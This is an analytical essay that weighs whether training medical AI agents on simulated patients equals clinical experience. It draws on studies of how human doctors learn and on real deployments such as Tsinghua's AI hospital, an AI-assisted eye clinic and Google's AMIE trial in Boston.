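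AlphaGo Zero's opponent was also a copy of itself, so it got stronger whenever the program did. Agent Hospital's patients come from a generator whose cases don't get harder as the doctor agents improve. In seven departments, the agents already choose a "correct" examination for all 200 test patients. Those agents can learn little more about ordering tests from the same generator, whether the extra patients equal two years of practice at 100 patients a week or twenty years.

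## How human clinicians improve with cases

When Li and colleagues convert simulated patients into years of practice, they assume that human doctors become more accurate with every patient they see. Research on doctors and medical students supports this for narrow skills practised with immediate feedback. But the number of patients a student has seen is only weakly linked to exam results, and studies of long careers find that performance falls more often than it rises.

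### Patients seen and exam scores

MedQA can show whether simulated practice gives an agent real medical skill only if clinical experience affects exam scores, and it has little effect on human students' scores.

In *Clinical experience, performance in final examinations, and learning style in medical students*, McManus, Richards and colleagues (1998) followed two cohorts of British medical students to their final exams. In their last year, the students reported their experience of acute illnesses, operations and practical procedures (50 items for the first cohort, 67 for the second). The correlation between experience and exam results was close to zero in both cohorts, at 0.048 among 215 students in the first and −0.024 among 176 in the second. Even at the top of the 95% interval for the first cohort, about 0.18, experience would account for only 3% of the variation in exam results. School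 grades from before medical school predicted the results much better, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.28.

Students' experience correlated no more strongly with their scores on the clinical parts of the exam than with their scores on the whole exam. McManus and colleagues suggest two explanations. The exam may not test what students learn from patients, such as how to talk to them, list possible diagnoses and choose tests. Or students may see many patients without learning much from them. The correlations can't show which explanation is right, and they rely on what students remembered of their own experience.

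*Relationship of Clinical Encounters to End-of-rotation Exam Scores for Fourth-year Students* (Jin, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) used hospital records, which give more exact counts, to find how many patients 108 American students saw during four weeks in emergency medicine. The students saw an average of 55 patients each, then took an exam with 55 multiple-choice questions. Each additional patient was associated with a score 0.134 percentage points higher (interval 0.018 to 0.249). Each question was worth 1.8 points, so one more correct answer was associated with about 14 more patients. With a looser definition of which patients a student had seen, the estimate fell to 0.089 points and the interval included zero.

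The paper's conclusion that the number of patients had minimal or no impact is slightly too strong, because the result for its main measure is statistically significant. But the patients may not have caused the higher scores, since keen students may both see more patients and study more. Jin and colleagues also cite weak correlations from other specialties (0.19 in paediatrics, 0.14 in neurology and 0.01 to 0.17 in internal medicine) and earlier work that found no correlation among emergency medicine residents (doctors in specialist training).

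All these studies compare students who saw many patients with students who saw somewhat fewer. In emergency medicine, most students saw between about 43 and 66. The comparison doesn't measure how much students learned from their first 40 patients, who may well have taught them the most. An agent's curve starts at zero patients, so it includes this early learning.

A practical exam may detect more of the benefit of experience than a written one. *Could clinical experience during clerkship enhance students' clinical performance?* found that students with more experience on their hospital placements performed slightly better in clinical tasks. Even so, 38% of the students thought role play with friends was the best preparation for their practical exam, and 34% chose books.

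In Agent Hospital's exam results, the simulated patients added only one or two correct answers out of 72. The agent may have learned more from them than that, because exams barely measure experience in humans either. A high MedQA score is also poor evidence of experience, since well-read students who have seen few patients and language models that have seen none can both get one.

### Years in practice and quality of care

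Doctors who have practised for longer have seen more patients, but they don't reliably provide better care. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care*, collected 62 evaluations of doctors' knowledge or care and sorted them by how performance changed with age or years in practice:

| Performance of doctors with more years in practice | Evaluations |
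|---|---|
| Worse on every outcome | 32 |
| Worse on some outcomes, no different on others | 13 |
| Better up to a point, then worse | 2 |
| No different | 13 |
| Better on some outcomes, no different on others | 1 |
| Better on every outcome | 1 |

All 12 evaluations of medical knowledge found that older or longer-serving doctors knew less. In one, a survey of 1,211 doctors about heart attack treatments, those under 40 were more likely to know which drugs improve survival and less likely to believe in preventive lidocaine, which trials had discredited. Some of the older doctors had presumably learned to use lidocaine when it was standard treatment, so part of their experience was out of date. In a survey of 278 psychiatrists, the odds of diagnosing depression correctly were 41% lower for each additional decade of age or practice.

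A case library can go out of date too. If guidelines change, the stored cases and rules still contain the old treatment, and the agent retrieves them regardless of their age.

Because the review counts results, it gives a survey of 56 doctors as much weight as one of 3,000. Comparing older with younger doctors also mixes the effects of experience with those of ageing and of having trained decades earlier. *Can a doctor be too old to practice medicine?* notes that age makes it harder to retrieve known information and learn new skills, so experience could be helping older doctors while age holds them back.

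The two years of practice that Li and colleagues have in mind come at the start of a career, and most of these studies provide little evidence about that period. An evaluation of 454 doctors is an exception. It found that doctors with 6 to 15 years in practice gave better care than those with fewer or more years, which is consistent with early improvement followed by decline.

*Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality*, a more recent review of 52 studies published between June 2004 and November 2020, found no clear link between experience and the overall quality of care. This finding is milder than that of Choudhry and colleagues, but it also doesn't support the idea that doctors become more skilled with years of practice.

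#### Age, caseload and deaths in hospital

If experienced doctors get the sickest patients, their results will make them look worse than they are. *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) largely avoided this problem by studying hospitalists, doctors who treat patients on hospital wards and receive them according to their work shifts. It compared doctors at the same hospital, using data on 736,537 admissions and 18,854 doctors.

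Patients of older doctors died slightly more often. After adjustment for differences between patients, 10.8% of those whose doctor was under 40 died within 30 days, reports MDedge, a medical news site. The rate was 11.1% for doctors in their forties, 11.3% for those in their fifties and 12.1% for those aged 60 or over. According to Harvard Medical School, where several of the researchers work, the oldest group had one more death for every 77 patients than the youngest.

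Among doctors with many patients, however, the doctor's age made no difference to patient mortality. Regular practice may preserve skill, in which case the number of patients a doctor sees now matters more than the career total. But the older doctors who still treat many patients may also be the ones who have stayed fit and capable, while others have cut back. On either explanation, the total number of patients in a career, which the conversion into years uses, is a poor measure of skill.

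### Surgery and other procedures

The evidence for practice is stronger in surgery. *Physicians’ clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* found that more experienced doctors provided safer care, particularly in surgical fields. In 2003, John Birkmeyer and colleagues examined the records of 474,108 older Americans who had undergone one of eight major operations on the heart, blood vessels or a cancer. For all eight, patients were more likely to die if their surgeon performed the operation rarely rather than often. The odds of death were 1.24 times as high for lung surgery and 3.61 times as high for pancreatic surgery.

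Surgeons may get better by operating often, but good surgeons also operate often because other doctors send them patients, so comparing busy and less busy surgeons can't separate the two effects. In 2006, Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano addressed this problem by studying heart surgeons who worked at more than one hospital. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved with the number of operations the surgeon had recently done there, but not significantly with the number done at other hospitals. Talent alone can't easily explain this, because a surgeon has the same talent at every hospital. So practice does seem to help, but much of the benefit apparently depends on familiar colleagues, equipment and routines. Similarly, the lessons DxEvolve learned in Boston helped only about half as much at a second hospital.

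Following one person also excludes differences between people. *Learning curve of distal transradial access for coronary intervention* describes one doctor's first 150 attempts at reaching the heart's arteries through an artery in the hand. The success rate rose steeply and levelled off after about 75 cases. The number of needle punctures and the time per puncture kept falling until about 100 cases. Other doctors might need many more or many fewer cases, and one doctor's curve can't show how much they differ.

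Surgeons don't improve indefinitely. *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality* combined ten studies with 1.67 million patients and found that mortality was 1.14 times as high among patients of older surgeons as among patients of middle-aged ones (interval 1.02 to 1.28). The results varied a good deal between studies, and major complications were no more frequent with older surgeons.

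### Learning curves with immediate feedback

The human learning curves closest to an agent's come from experiments in which trainees work through a long series of X-rays or ECGs and see the correct answer after each one. As with the agents' curves, practice is measured in number of cases, and the trainees start as beginners.

Eighteen doctors training in paediatrics each read X-rays of 234 children's ankles. For each case, they decided whether the ankle was normal, marked where any injury was, and then saw the radiologist's report. On average, their accuracy started at about 50%, rose fastest over the first 100 cases and levelled off at around 72%. The individual curves varied widely, and some fell in places. *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* recorded 27 or 28 seconds per case for X-rays of this kind. At that pace, all 234 cases take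 less than two hours.

These accuracies are cumulative, as in some of Agent Hospital's curves. The share of injuries that the trainees detected was 54% after 50 cases and 60% after all 234. If injuries were spread evenly through the series, the trainees found

$$\frac{234 \times 0.60 - 50 \times 0.54}{184} \approx 0.62$$

or 62% of the injuries in the last 184 cases. They were still missing more than a third.

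#### ECGs and a test on new cases

In *Quantifying the medical student learning curve for ECG rhythm strip interpretation*, Waechter, Reading and colleagues (2019) measured how much practice with feedback helps students with new cases. First-year students at two Canadian universities practised online with rhythm strips, short ECG recordings that each show one of 14 diagnoses, including a normal rhythm. After each answer, the program gave the correct one and explained any mistake. Each of its three modules had one strip per diagnosis, for a total of 42 different strips, and students who wanted more practice repeated them. The average student completed 59 strips.

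Repetition makes accuracy during practice hard to interpret, just as it did when MedEvoEval's agent went through the same 500 cases three times. But the exam at the University of Calgary used strips that the students had never seen. Waechter and colleagues fitted a Gompertz function to the results, a curve that climbs quickly and then approaches a ceiling:

$$Y(M) = 88\,\exp\left(-0.51\,e^{-0.47M}\right)$$

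Here $Y$ is the exam score in per cent and $M$ is the number of modules practised. A second formula, $T(M) = 671M/(12.1+M)$, gives the practice time in minutes. Together, they predict the following for an average student:

| Strips practised | Examples of each diagnosis | Exam score | Practice time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 64% | 51 minutes |
| 28 | 2 | 72% | 95 minutes |
| 56 | 4 | 81% | 167 minutes |
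| 140 | 10 | 88% | 304 minutes |

A student needs 34 strips and just under two hours to reach 75%. The students chose how much to practise beyond the first module, so some of the rise may come from keener students who would have scored higher anyway.

Other image-reading tasks give similar numbers. *Inter-reader agreement in multimodality imaging of carotid plaque-RADS* measured doctors' agreement with an expert when grading deposits in the neck arteries. It did so separately for each block of 50 patients, which is the human equivalent of segment accuracy. Most readers levelled off after 100 to 150 patients, but beginners with ultrasound needed about 200. *Competency Based Learning of Pediatric Musculoskeletal Radiographs Using ImageSim*, a conference poster by Boutis, Lee and colleagues, reports that residents needed about 120 cases, or one hour, to reach the required standard in most sets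 of children's X-rays. Their accuracy rose by 13% on average.

Senior trainees may gain as much from such practice as junior ones. *Pediatric Musculoskeletal Radiograph Interpretation Among Orthopaedic Surgery Postgraduate Trainees* reports that most trainee surgeons reached the standard for at least one part of the body within an hour, and it found no evidence that the gains depended on their level of training. Senior trainees would probably have gained less if their ordinary work had already taught them this skill.

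#### The human and agent curves side by side

| Learner | Task | Cases before progress slows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year students | 14 diagnoses from ECG strips | About 56, or 4 per diagnosis | 81% on new strips, with a ceiling of 88% |
| Trainee paediatricians | Normal and injured ankles | 100 to 150 | About 72%, cumulative |
| Agent Hospital, cardiology and nephrology | About 16 diseases per department | About 2,000, or 125 per disease | Above 90% after 20,000 patients |
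| DxEvolve | Four abdominal diseases | About 1,000, or 250 per disease | Up 9 points |

All four curves rise quickly and then flatten, so Agent Hospital's curves do resemble human learning in shape. But people's progress slowed after far fewer cases. Students made most of their improvement within the first four examples of each heart rhythm, whereas the agents kept improving quickly for more than 100 patients per disease. Agent Hospital's agents ended with higher accuracy, but they worked from written records that already described the findings, while the trainees had to spot the fractures themselves.

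The tasks are too different to establish how many simulated patients equal one human case. But they do make it odd to count them one-to-one, as the assumption of 100 patients a week does. If people learn more than agents from each case, 10,000 simulated patients are equivalent to fewer than 10,000 human cases.

Equal scores can mislead just as easily as equal numbers of patients. *EYE-ECG* cites a combined analysis of 78 studies in which medical students interpreted ECGs with an average accuracy of 42% and cardiologists with 75%. The Canadian students reached 75% on their exam after two hours of an online course. That score doesn't show that they had gained a cardiologist's years of experience, because they had only learned to recognise 14 patterns on short strips. A full ECG, with its 12 simultaneous views of the heart, is much harder to read. The headlines that credited Agent Hospital's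 AI doctors with years of practice relied on much the same inference from 72 exam questions.

*Learning curves for point-of-care ultrasound image acquisition for novice learners* describes a plateau as a limit in a given context, which additional teaching may overcome. The same probably applies to agents if their new patients come from a different source.

#### Speed and forgetting

People also get faster with practice, and their speed often keeps improving after their accuracy levels off. The Canadian students' accuracy stopped rising clearly after three to five modules, but their time per module kept falling up to the eighth. In *Prostate MRI learning curves*, reading time fell most over the first 50 scans, by 101 seconds per scan for radiology trainees and 168 for urology trainees. By the 200th scan, it had fallen by 174 and 216 seconds in total. A doctor agent doesn't read faster with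 experience, although memory did shorten MedEvoEval's consultations by about one turn.

Agents retain what they learn better than human clinicians do. Boutis, Pecaric and colleagues had 106 trainees practise on 80 elbow X-rays, then randomly assigned them to groups. One group had no further tests for a year, and its skill fell by 8.1% relative to the others. The others read 20 test cases every two months and had no measurable loss of skill, with or without feedback on those cases. An agent's stored cases don't fade, so it needs no refresher practice as long as newer items don't displace useful ones from the prompt.

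### Deliberate practice and trustworthy intuition

An hour with an X-ray program can teach a trainee more than months of ordinary work because it is spent on deliberate practice. The psychologist Anders Ericsson used this term for working with full attention on a particular weakness, getting immediate feedback and trying again. Ordinary work rarely offers this. Ericsson argued that many professionals reach an acceptable level, begin to work automatically and then stop improving, however many years they continue. *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice* points out that the X-rays doctors happen to see at the bedside are often too few to build expertise and don't let them work on individual weaknesses.

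Researchers disagree about how much of the difference in people's performance deliberate practice explains. Brooke Macnamara and colleagues combined 88 studies in 2014 and found that it accounted for 26% of the differences in games such as chess, 21% in music and less than 1% in the professions. Ericsson objected that many of those studies had counted any kind of practice, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. The X-ray experiments partly avoid this dispute because they record every case and every answer. They show that trainees improve with such practice, but not how much of the difference between an average and an excellent doctor it explains.

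MedAgent-Zero has some features of deliberate practice, such as immediate feedback and reflection on mistakes. But the generator doesn't choose patients based on the agent's weaknesses. Influenza B, the hardest disease in the first version, appeared no more often than the others. A human teacher would have assigned more influenza B patients, and the generator could do the same with little extra effort.

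#### When experts can trust their intuition

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked in 2009 when people should trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied the skilled intuition of firefighters and nurses. They agreed that the expert's environment must be regular enough for recognisable signs to predict what will happen, and that the expert must have had a long time to learn those signs from prompt and accurate feedback. People can feel just as sure when neither condition holds, so an expert's confidence is not a reason to trust the intuition.

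Doctors in some specialties get better feedback on their decisions than doctors in others. An anaesthetist who gives a drug sees the patient's blood pressure respond within minutes, but a radiologist who overlooks a small tumour may never hear about it. Doctors can therefore practise for years without regularly finding out about their mistakes, which may help explain why years in practice predict the quality of care so poorly.

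Feedback can also be prompt but misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself. Each new case strengthened his confidence in his judgement.

Agent Hospital meets both conditions inside its simulation. Its patients follow regular patterns, because each disease has one description, and the agent gets feedback on every decision, so its "intuition" about these patients deserves trust. Whether that trust extends to real patients depends on whether the patterns and feedback are also correct outside the simulation. The answer key in the first version listed a COVID-19 infection as a severe cold. An agent that learned from it was in the same position as the typhoid doctor, because every similar patient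 confirmed the mistake.

### What a stored case leaves out

Many things that doctors learn from patients don't fit into a written question and answer. A doctor who presses on a painful abdomen feels whether the muscles tighten, and learns over time to tell whether the cause is nervousness or an inflamed appendix. In a written record, someone has already made that judgement and recorded it as a phrase such as "abdominal guarding". An agent can learn what the phrase suggests, but it gets no practice in deciding when to use it.

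Illnesses also develop over time. A family doctor who treats a cough may see the patient again three weeks later, perhaps because the cough has gone but the patient is losing weight. The doctor then has to reconsider the first diagnosis. Agent Hospital's agents learn nothing from what happens to a patient later.

Doctors must often act without knowing what is wrong, and sometimes they never find out. They learn when to order another test, when to treat a suspected disease and when to wait. Training does not teach an agent that waiting can be the best decision if it supplies the correct answers for every patient and always requires the agent to choose an examination, a disease and a treatment.

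Finally, doctors are responsible for their decisions. A doctor who misses a cancer may have to explain the mistake to the patient, and will probably remember the case for the rest of their career. It's hard to measure how much this responsibility improves a doctor's accuracy, and fear of blame can also do harm, for example by leading to unnecessary tests. But responsibility is part of what people mean when they call a doctor experienced, and a program that has only answered questions has never had any.

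A simulation could close some of these gaps, though it can't teach an agent to examine a patient by hand. It could follow a patient for months, withhold the correct answer in some cases, or let the agent wait. OpenHospital and MedEvoEval already make their agents ask for information.

Supporters of simulated practice can fairly reply that much of clinical experience teaches badly. Real patients arrive in no useful order and often leave without a clear outcome. A simulation can supply a hundred varied cases in an hour and mark each one immediately, and the X-ray experiments show that people learn quickly under those conditions. *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice* makes a similar argument for image libraries, which can hold hundreds of X-rays with verified diagnoses and include every important type of injury. A trainee might need years to see the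 same range at work.

Medical educators also claim that hours of practice can replace years of waiting for the right patients. Their claim is narrower because it covers one skill at a time, and they use X-rays from real patients. DxEvolve's practice was closer to this approach than Agent Hospital's, because it used hospital records and didn't depend on how a language model portrays each disease.

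## What happens with real patients

In Beijing, doctor agents that practised on simulated patients now help human doctors treat real ones. According to the published figures, the human doctors work faster and usually accept the agents' advice, but the figures don't show how often the advice is right. Trials of other medical AI systems have measured more, and in those trials, performance on exams and with simulated patients predicted some results well and others badly.

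### The AI hospital at Beijing Tsinghua Changgung

Tsinghua University set up its AI hospital in April 2025 at Beijing Tsinghua Changgung, an existing hospital with its own online clinic. By July 2026, it had been in trial operation for more than a year, according to Beijing Daily's *已开设26个科室，清华AI医院越来越“聪明”* (2026). The 26 departments reported in the article, which draws on information from the university, belong to the virtual hospital, where AI doctors treat more than a million patient agents. At Changgung itself, outpatient clinics in 18 departments were testing the system by that month, Aiping Ma reported from Tairex's launch event.

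Each participating doctor works with a personal agent, which begins as a copy of an AI doctor from the virtual hospital and adapts to the human doctor's reasoning, wording and habits with every visit. Wang Ye, a neurologist, keeps his agent open on the screen next to the hospital's software. While a patient describes the problem, the agent drafts the medical record and suggests tests, possible diagnoses and treatments, but Wang still makes every final decision. Wang says he now writes records much faster and has more time for patients' questions. His agent has helped him with more than 1,400 real patients.

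More than 40 doctors use the system, and their efficiency has reportedly risen by 30%. Aiping Ma says this figure is based on the length of outpatient visits, so it measures speed. Neither article explains the calculation. If visits used to take ten minutes, the figure could mean that they now take 30% less time, or seven minutes, or that doctors see 30% more patients per hour, which would make each visit about 7.7 minutes. The figures come from the university and the company, which both have an interest in a good result.

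Much of the time saved may come from paperwork, which requires little skill in diagnosis. A neurosurgeon told Xiaohua Ma that an agent that records and summarises the discussion before an operation saves about half the work. West China Hospital in Chengdu says its documentation agent wrote more than 1.1 million records in 2025 and saved doctors over 300,000 hours, according to China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026). That is about 16 minutes per record.

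#### Advice that doctors accept

Beijing Daily also reports that doctors accept more than 90% of an agent's advice once it has worked with them on 200 cases. This figure comes closest, of those from the live system, to a curve of accuracy against the number of real patients treated. If Wang's 1,400 cases were spread evenly over 15 months, his agent would have reached 200 after about two months.

But a doctor can accept wrong advice. The agent learns its doctor's habits, so the two should agree more and more even if some of those habits are bad. If a doctor prescribes antibiotics for every cold, the agent will start to suggest them, and the doctor will accept. Doctors may also check the advice less carefully as they get used to the agent. The article also gives no acceptance rate for the first few cases, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

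The 90% also can't be credited to simulated practice, because the agents reach it only after 200 real cases. They may leave the virtual hospital with sound medical skills and need the real cases only to learn a doctor's style, or they may still have a lot of medicine to learn. As a first step towards finding out, doctors could write down their own diagnosis before they see the agent's, especially if someone compared both with the patient's records a few weeks later.

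### An eye clinic run with AI agents

Changgung also took part in a second project, an eye clinic designed around AI from the start. The clinic has used its agents since November 2025, according to *Chinese Clinic Uses AI on Real Ophthalmology Patients* (Parker, 2026). Yan and colleagues described the clinic's first months in *Nature Medicine* in September 2026, and *China Just Let AI Run an Eye Clinic. Here's What Happened* (Nield, 2026) summarised their results.

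Five kinds of agent support a patient's care at the clinic, with eye doctors in charge throughout. Before the visit, one organises the patient's symptoms and medical history, and another works out how urgent the case is and which examinations to schedule. A third combines the results to support the diagnosis, a fourth supplies information for decisions about care, and a fifth handles patient education and follow-up. *China crea una clínica oftalmológica gestionada por inteligencia artificial* (Piacente, 2026) explains that each agent passes its information on to the next stage.

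At first, the system was fairly poor at recognising diseases such as glaucoma in images of the eye. It had learned from nearly 27,000 hospital images, many of them unclear or incompletely labelled. Its performance improved greatly after eye specialists added 1,426 sharp, correctly labelled images. The small set was more useful than the large one, which is another reason to distrust the number of cases as a measure of experience.

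With the new images, the system reached an AUROC of over 0.93. This measure is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen healthy one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s_{\text{diseased}} > s_{\text{healthy}}\big)$$

An AUROC of 0.93 therefore doesn't mean that 93% of diagnoses are correct. Suppose the scores of diseased and healthy eyes follow two bell curves of the same width, and the clinic sets the threshold so that the program classifies the same share of each group correctly. That share would be about 85%. If 50 of 1,000 eyes have the disease, the program would flag about 43 of those 50 and about 141 of the 950 healthy eyes, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged eyes would have the disease.

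#### Too many clicks

The clinic's main difficulty was that staff largely stopped using the agents. Use started high, but about five months after the launch, staff used them in only 41 of one month's 1,113 examinations, or fewer than 4%. Yan and colleagues then made the system faster and reduced the clicks and typing it required. The next month, staff used it in 259 of 1,126 examinations, or 23%. The increase is too large to be explained by chance, but there was no comparison group, so renewed attention from the researchers may also have contributed.

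China Daily describes similar trouble at East Hospital in Shanghai, where some doctors hesitated to use a medical language model because it could take 20 to 40 seconds to respond. How widely a department used the model also depended partly on whether its head liked it. Agent Hospital's curves can't predict these problems, because its doctor agents don't have to persuade human colleagues to use them.

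Yan and colleagues also found that the system improves only if doctors give feedback quickly, and that several weeks is too late. In a simulation, the agent sees the correct answer at once. Doctors start a case from a complaint such as blurred vision, while the eye clinic's AI tends to check whether a disease is present. Agent Hospital's generator also starts with the disease.

The press accounts describe training on images of real eyes and don't mention simulated patients. Unless the clinic's other agents practised on simulated patients, its results can't show whether such practice helps. The published figures are also about images and use of the system, while Yan and colleagues themselves argue that the real test is whether patients' health improves.

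Eye care also offers an example of a stronger design. The model EyeFM comes from a team led by Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, according to CGTN's *Chinese team advances AI vision model for eye care* (2025). The Danish medical journal Ugeskrift for Læger reports that in a randomised, double-blind trial with 668 participants, eye doctors who used EyeFM made correct diagnoses markedly more often than those who didn't. Changgung could run a similar trial with its doctors' personal agents.

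### Members of the public with a chatbot

People who ask a chatbot about their health at home usually have no doctor to check its answers. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied this situation in a randomised trial with 1,298 participants selected to match the UK's adult population, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. The participants, who weren't ill, received medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who is always tired and out of breath. They had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, for example see a family doctor or go to hospital.

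Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever it normally would, such as a search engine. Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* and heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* report these results:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
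|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | 34.5% at most | 44.2% at most |
| People using their usual resources | 47% | about 43% |

The models lost most of their advantage in conversation. They mentioned at least one correct condition in only 65% to 73% of cases, often because participants had left out important facts. Participants then failed to adopt roughly half of the correct suggestions. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that small changes in the wording of a question could produce very different answers, and that users had trouble telling good advice from bad when they received both.

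The first stage matters more for doctor agents, because a doctor agent still needs the facts but makes the diagnosis itself, so the patient doesn't have to pick the right one from a list. In most of Agent Hospital's published tests, the agent gets the symptoms as a complete written list, which is close to the condition in which the models scored 94.9%.

Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise online that the score for the models alone is somewhat misleading, because people with medical knowledge and experience with language models probably wrote the questions. Her criticism of the study's headline is fair, but it also supports the study's main lesson that the score depends on who describes the case. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. A doctor agent told to take a full history should also recover some of the missing facts.

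#### Exam scores as predictors

Bean and colleagues also compared users' results with the models' scores on MedQA exam questions. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the model's exam score was higher than its users' result. In some, the exam score was over 80% and the users' result was below 20%.

The gap between exam scores and results with users ranges from nothing to more than 60 points, which makes the exam a poor guide to how well users will do with a given medical problem. If the gap were the same for every model, the exam would still show which model was best. Li and colleagues rely on MedQA as their evidence that simulated practice works in the real world, and this trial gives reason to doubt that a gain on the exam will lead to a similar gain with people.

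The trial also compared people with simulated users. According to Scimex, Bean and colleagues conclude that neither existing benchmarks nor simulated interactions predict the difficulties that arise with human users. Many participants didn't know which facts were relevant, but simulated users tend to supply them.

### Making simulated patients more like real ones

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a tidy test case and a patient's own account the "preformulation gap". It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors had already reached the diagnosis they finally accepted in 66 cases after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history. An AI doctor that is given the history in a simulation therefore skips a large part of a doctor's work.

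*VeriSim* (2026) tested how well seven language models diagnosed simulated patients that communicated clearly, then repeated the test with simulated patients that communicated less clearly. All seven models were much less accurate in the second test. The best, Qwen-2.5-72B, fell from 84.5% to 69.2%, and the weakest, Mistral-7B, fell from 58.0% to 33.5%. Consultations also took 34% to 55% more turns.

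The ranking of the seven models did not change. Clear patients therefore showed which models were better, but they made every model look 15 to 25 points more accurate than unclear patients did. If this also holds for doctor agents, the rise in a curve of accuracy against patients treated may be more trustworthy than its final height. The comparison is limited because a language model played the unclear patients too. An agent that has practised on clear patients may also have learned to rely on their clarity, which would affect the rise as well.

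Simulated patients also resemble one another too much. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total score on a questionnaire, and found that the simulated patients' individual answers varied less. Better prompts, published patient profiles, larger models and models that reason before answering did not remove the difference. An agent that practises on such patients therefore sees too few unusual cases.

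Simulated patients are still useful for finding faults before a system is used with real people. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes simulated users for testing medical chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India. The chatbots judge how urgently someone needs care. The developers based the simulated users on real conversations, and local teams checked them. Testing this way reduced the number of failures that reached real users but didn't prevent them all, partly because real conversations are longer and more varied. People can also learn from simulated patients. *The Average Patient* cites a randomised study of more than 90 novice counsellors in which practice with simulated clients changed their measured skills.

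### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a conversational system that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested it at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025 and reported the results in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. *The Lancet* has since published the trial.

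Patients with an urgent but not life-threatening problem chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before their appointment. A doctor watched every conversation and could interrupt it. AMIE then sent a transcript and a summary to the doctor who would see the patient. A hundred patients completed the conversation, and 98 of them attended the appointment. Eight weeks later, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions determined each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records.

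| Position of the final diagnosis in AMIE's list | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55 of 98 | 56% |
| Among the first three | 73 of 98 | 74% |
| Among the first seven | 88 of 98 | 90% |

Libnanews' *AMIE* rightly warns against treating the 90% figure as the rate of correct diagnoses. AMIE's first suggestion was right for 56% of patients, with a margin of error of about ten points, and this includes suggestions that were very close to the final diagnosis but didn't match it exactly. However, AMIE had no test results, medical records or physical examination, whereas the agents that reached 95% in Agent Hospital had the test results and a list of possible diseases.

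The final diagnosis wasn't fully independent of AMIE. Many doctors had read its suggestions before they saw the patient. In 44 of the 60 surveys that doctors returned, they had reviewed AMIE's report, and in 25 of those they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis in the records. If AMIE's list influenced the doctor, and the doctor's opinion became the final diagnosis, AMIE would look more accurate than it was. Its accuracy was somewhat higher for the 52 patients without a confirming test than for the 46 with one, though the difference wasn't significant.

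#### AMIE compared with the doctors

Brodeur and colleagues also had physicians rate AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans alongside those of the patients' own doctors, without telling them which was which. The ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses ($p = 0.6$) or in the safety ($p = 1.0$) and appropriateness ($p = 0.1$) of the plans. With only 98 patients, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that AMIE was as good as the doctors. The doctors' plans were rated significantly more practical ($p = 0.003$) and better value for money ($p = 0.004$).

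The comparison was uneven in both directions. The doctors could examine the patients, open their records and read AMIE's report. But AMIE usually produced longer lists, and the researchers cut each pair to the same length so raters couldn't guess whose list was whose.

The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation, but they occasionally corrected AMIE, for instance when it described a past operation as upcoming. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports one such invented fact and clarifications in five cases. Libnanews writes that one doctor considered AMIE's report somewhat harmful because its mention of lymphoma, a cancer, may have frightened the patient. The study excluded pregnant patients, people with psychiatric complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. Its participants were younger than the clinic's usual patients, and they knew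 a doctor was watching.

#### How well simulation predicted the results

Before the Boston trial, Google's researchers tested AMIE on actors who played patients. Those tests predicted some of the trial's results. Physicians who read the conversations with real patients rated them highly, even higher than the conversations with actors in an earlier study, although the trial also used a newer model.

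AMIE made better diagnoses and plans than doctors when the patients were actors and the doctors could communicate only by text. It had no clear advantage when doctors could speak to and examine real patients, and its plans were less practical than theirs. Part of its earlier lead therefore probably came from restricting the doctors to text.

Real patients also trusted AMIE less than the actors had. Fewer than half thought it seemed honest or would keep their information confidential. Actors describe invented illnesses and have little reason to worry about privacy, so a simulation is unlikely to measure trust well. Still, patients' general attitude to AI improved after the conversation, and most would have been happy to use AMIE again.

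### How much simulated practice contributed

The version of AMIE in the Boston trial ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, without further medical training. Its developers used simulated conversations and extensive advice from clinicians to adjust the prompts and the stages of the consultation. Halfway through the trial, they switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because the system had become slow. NDTV's *Google AI Medical Assistant Shows Doctor-Level Diagnostic Reasoning* gives simulated patients a larger role in its account of the trial, explaining that AMIE learned through "self-play", with AI systems as both doctor and patient.

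So simulated patients helped prepare a system that then worked acceptably with real ones, which is encouraging. But every patient in the trial talked to the adjusted system, so we can't tell how much the simulated patients helped. Gemini with a simple prompt might have done as well or much worse. Brodeur and colleagues also don't report a curve of AMIE's accuracy against the number of simulated conversations. Unlike Agent Hospital's agents, AMIE didn't build up a library of cases from those conversations.

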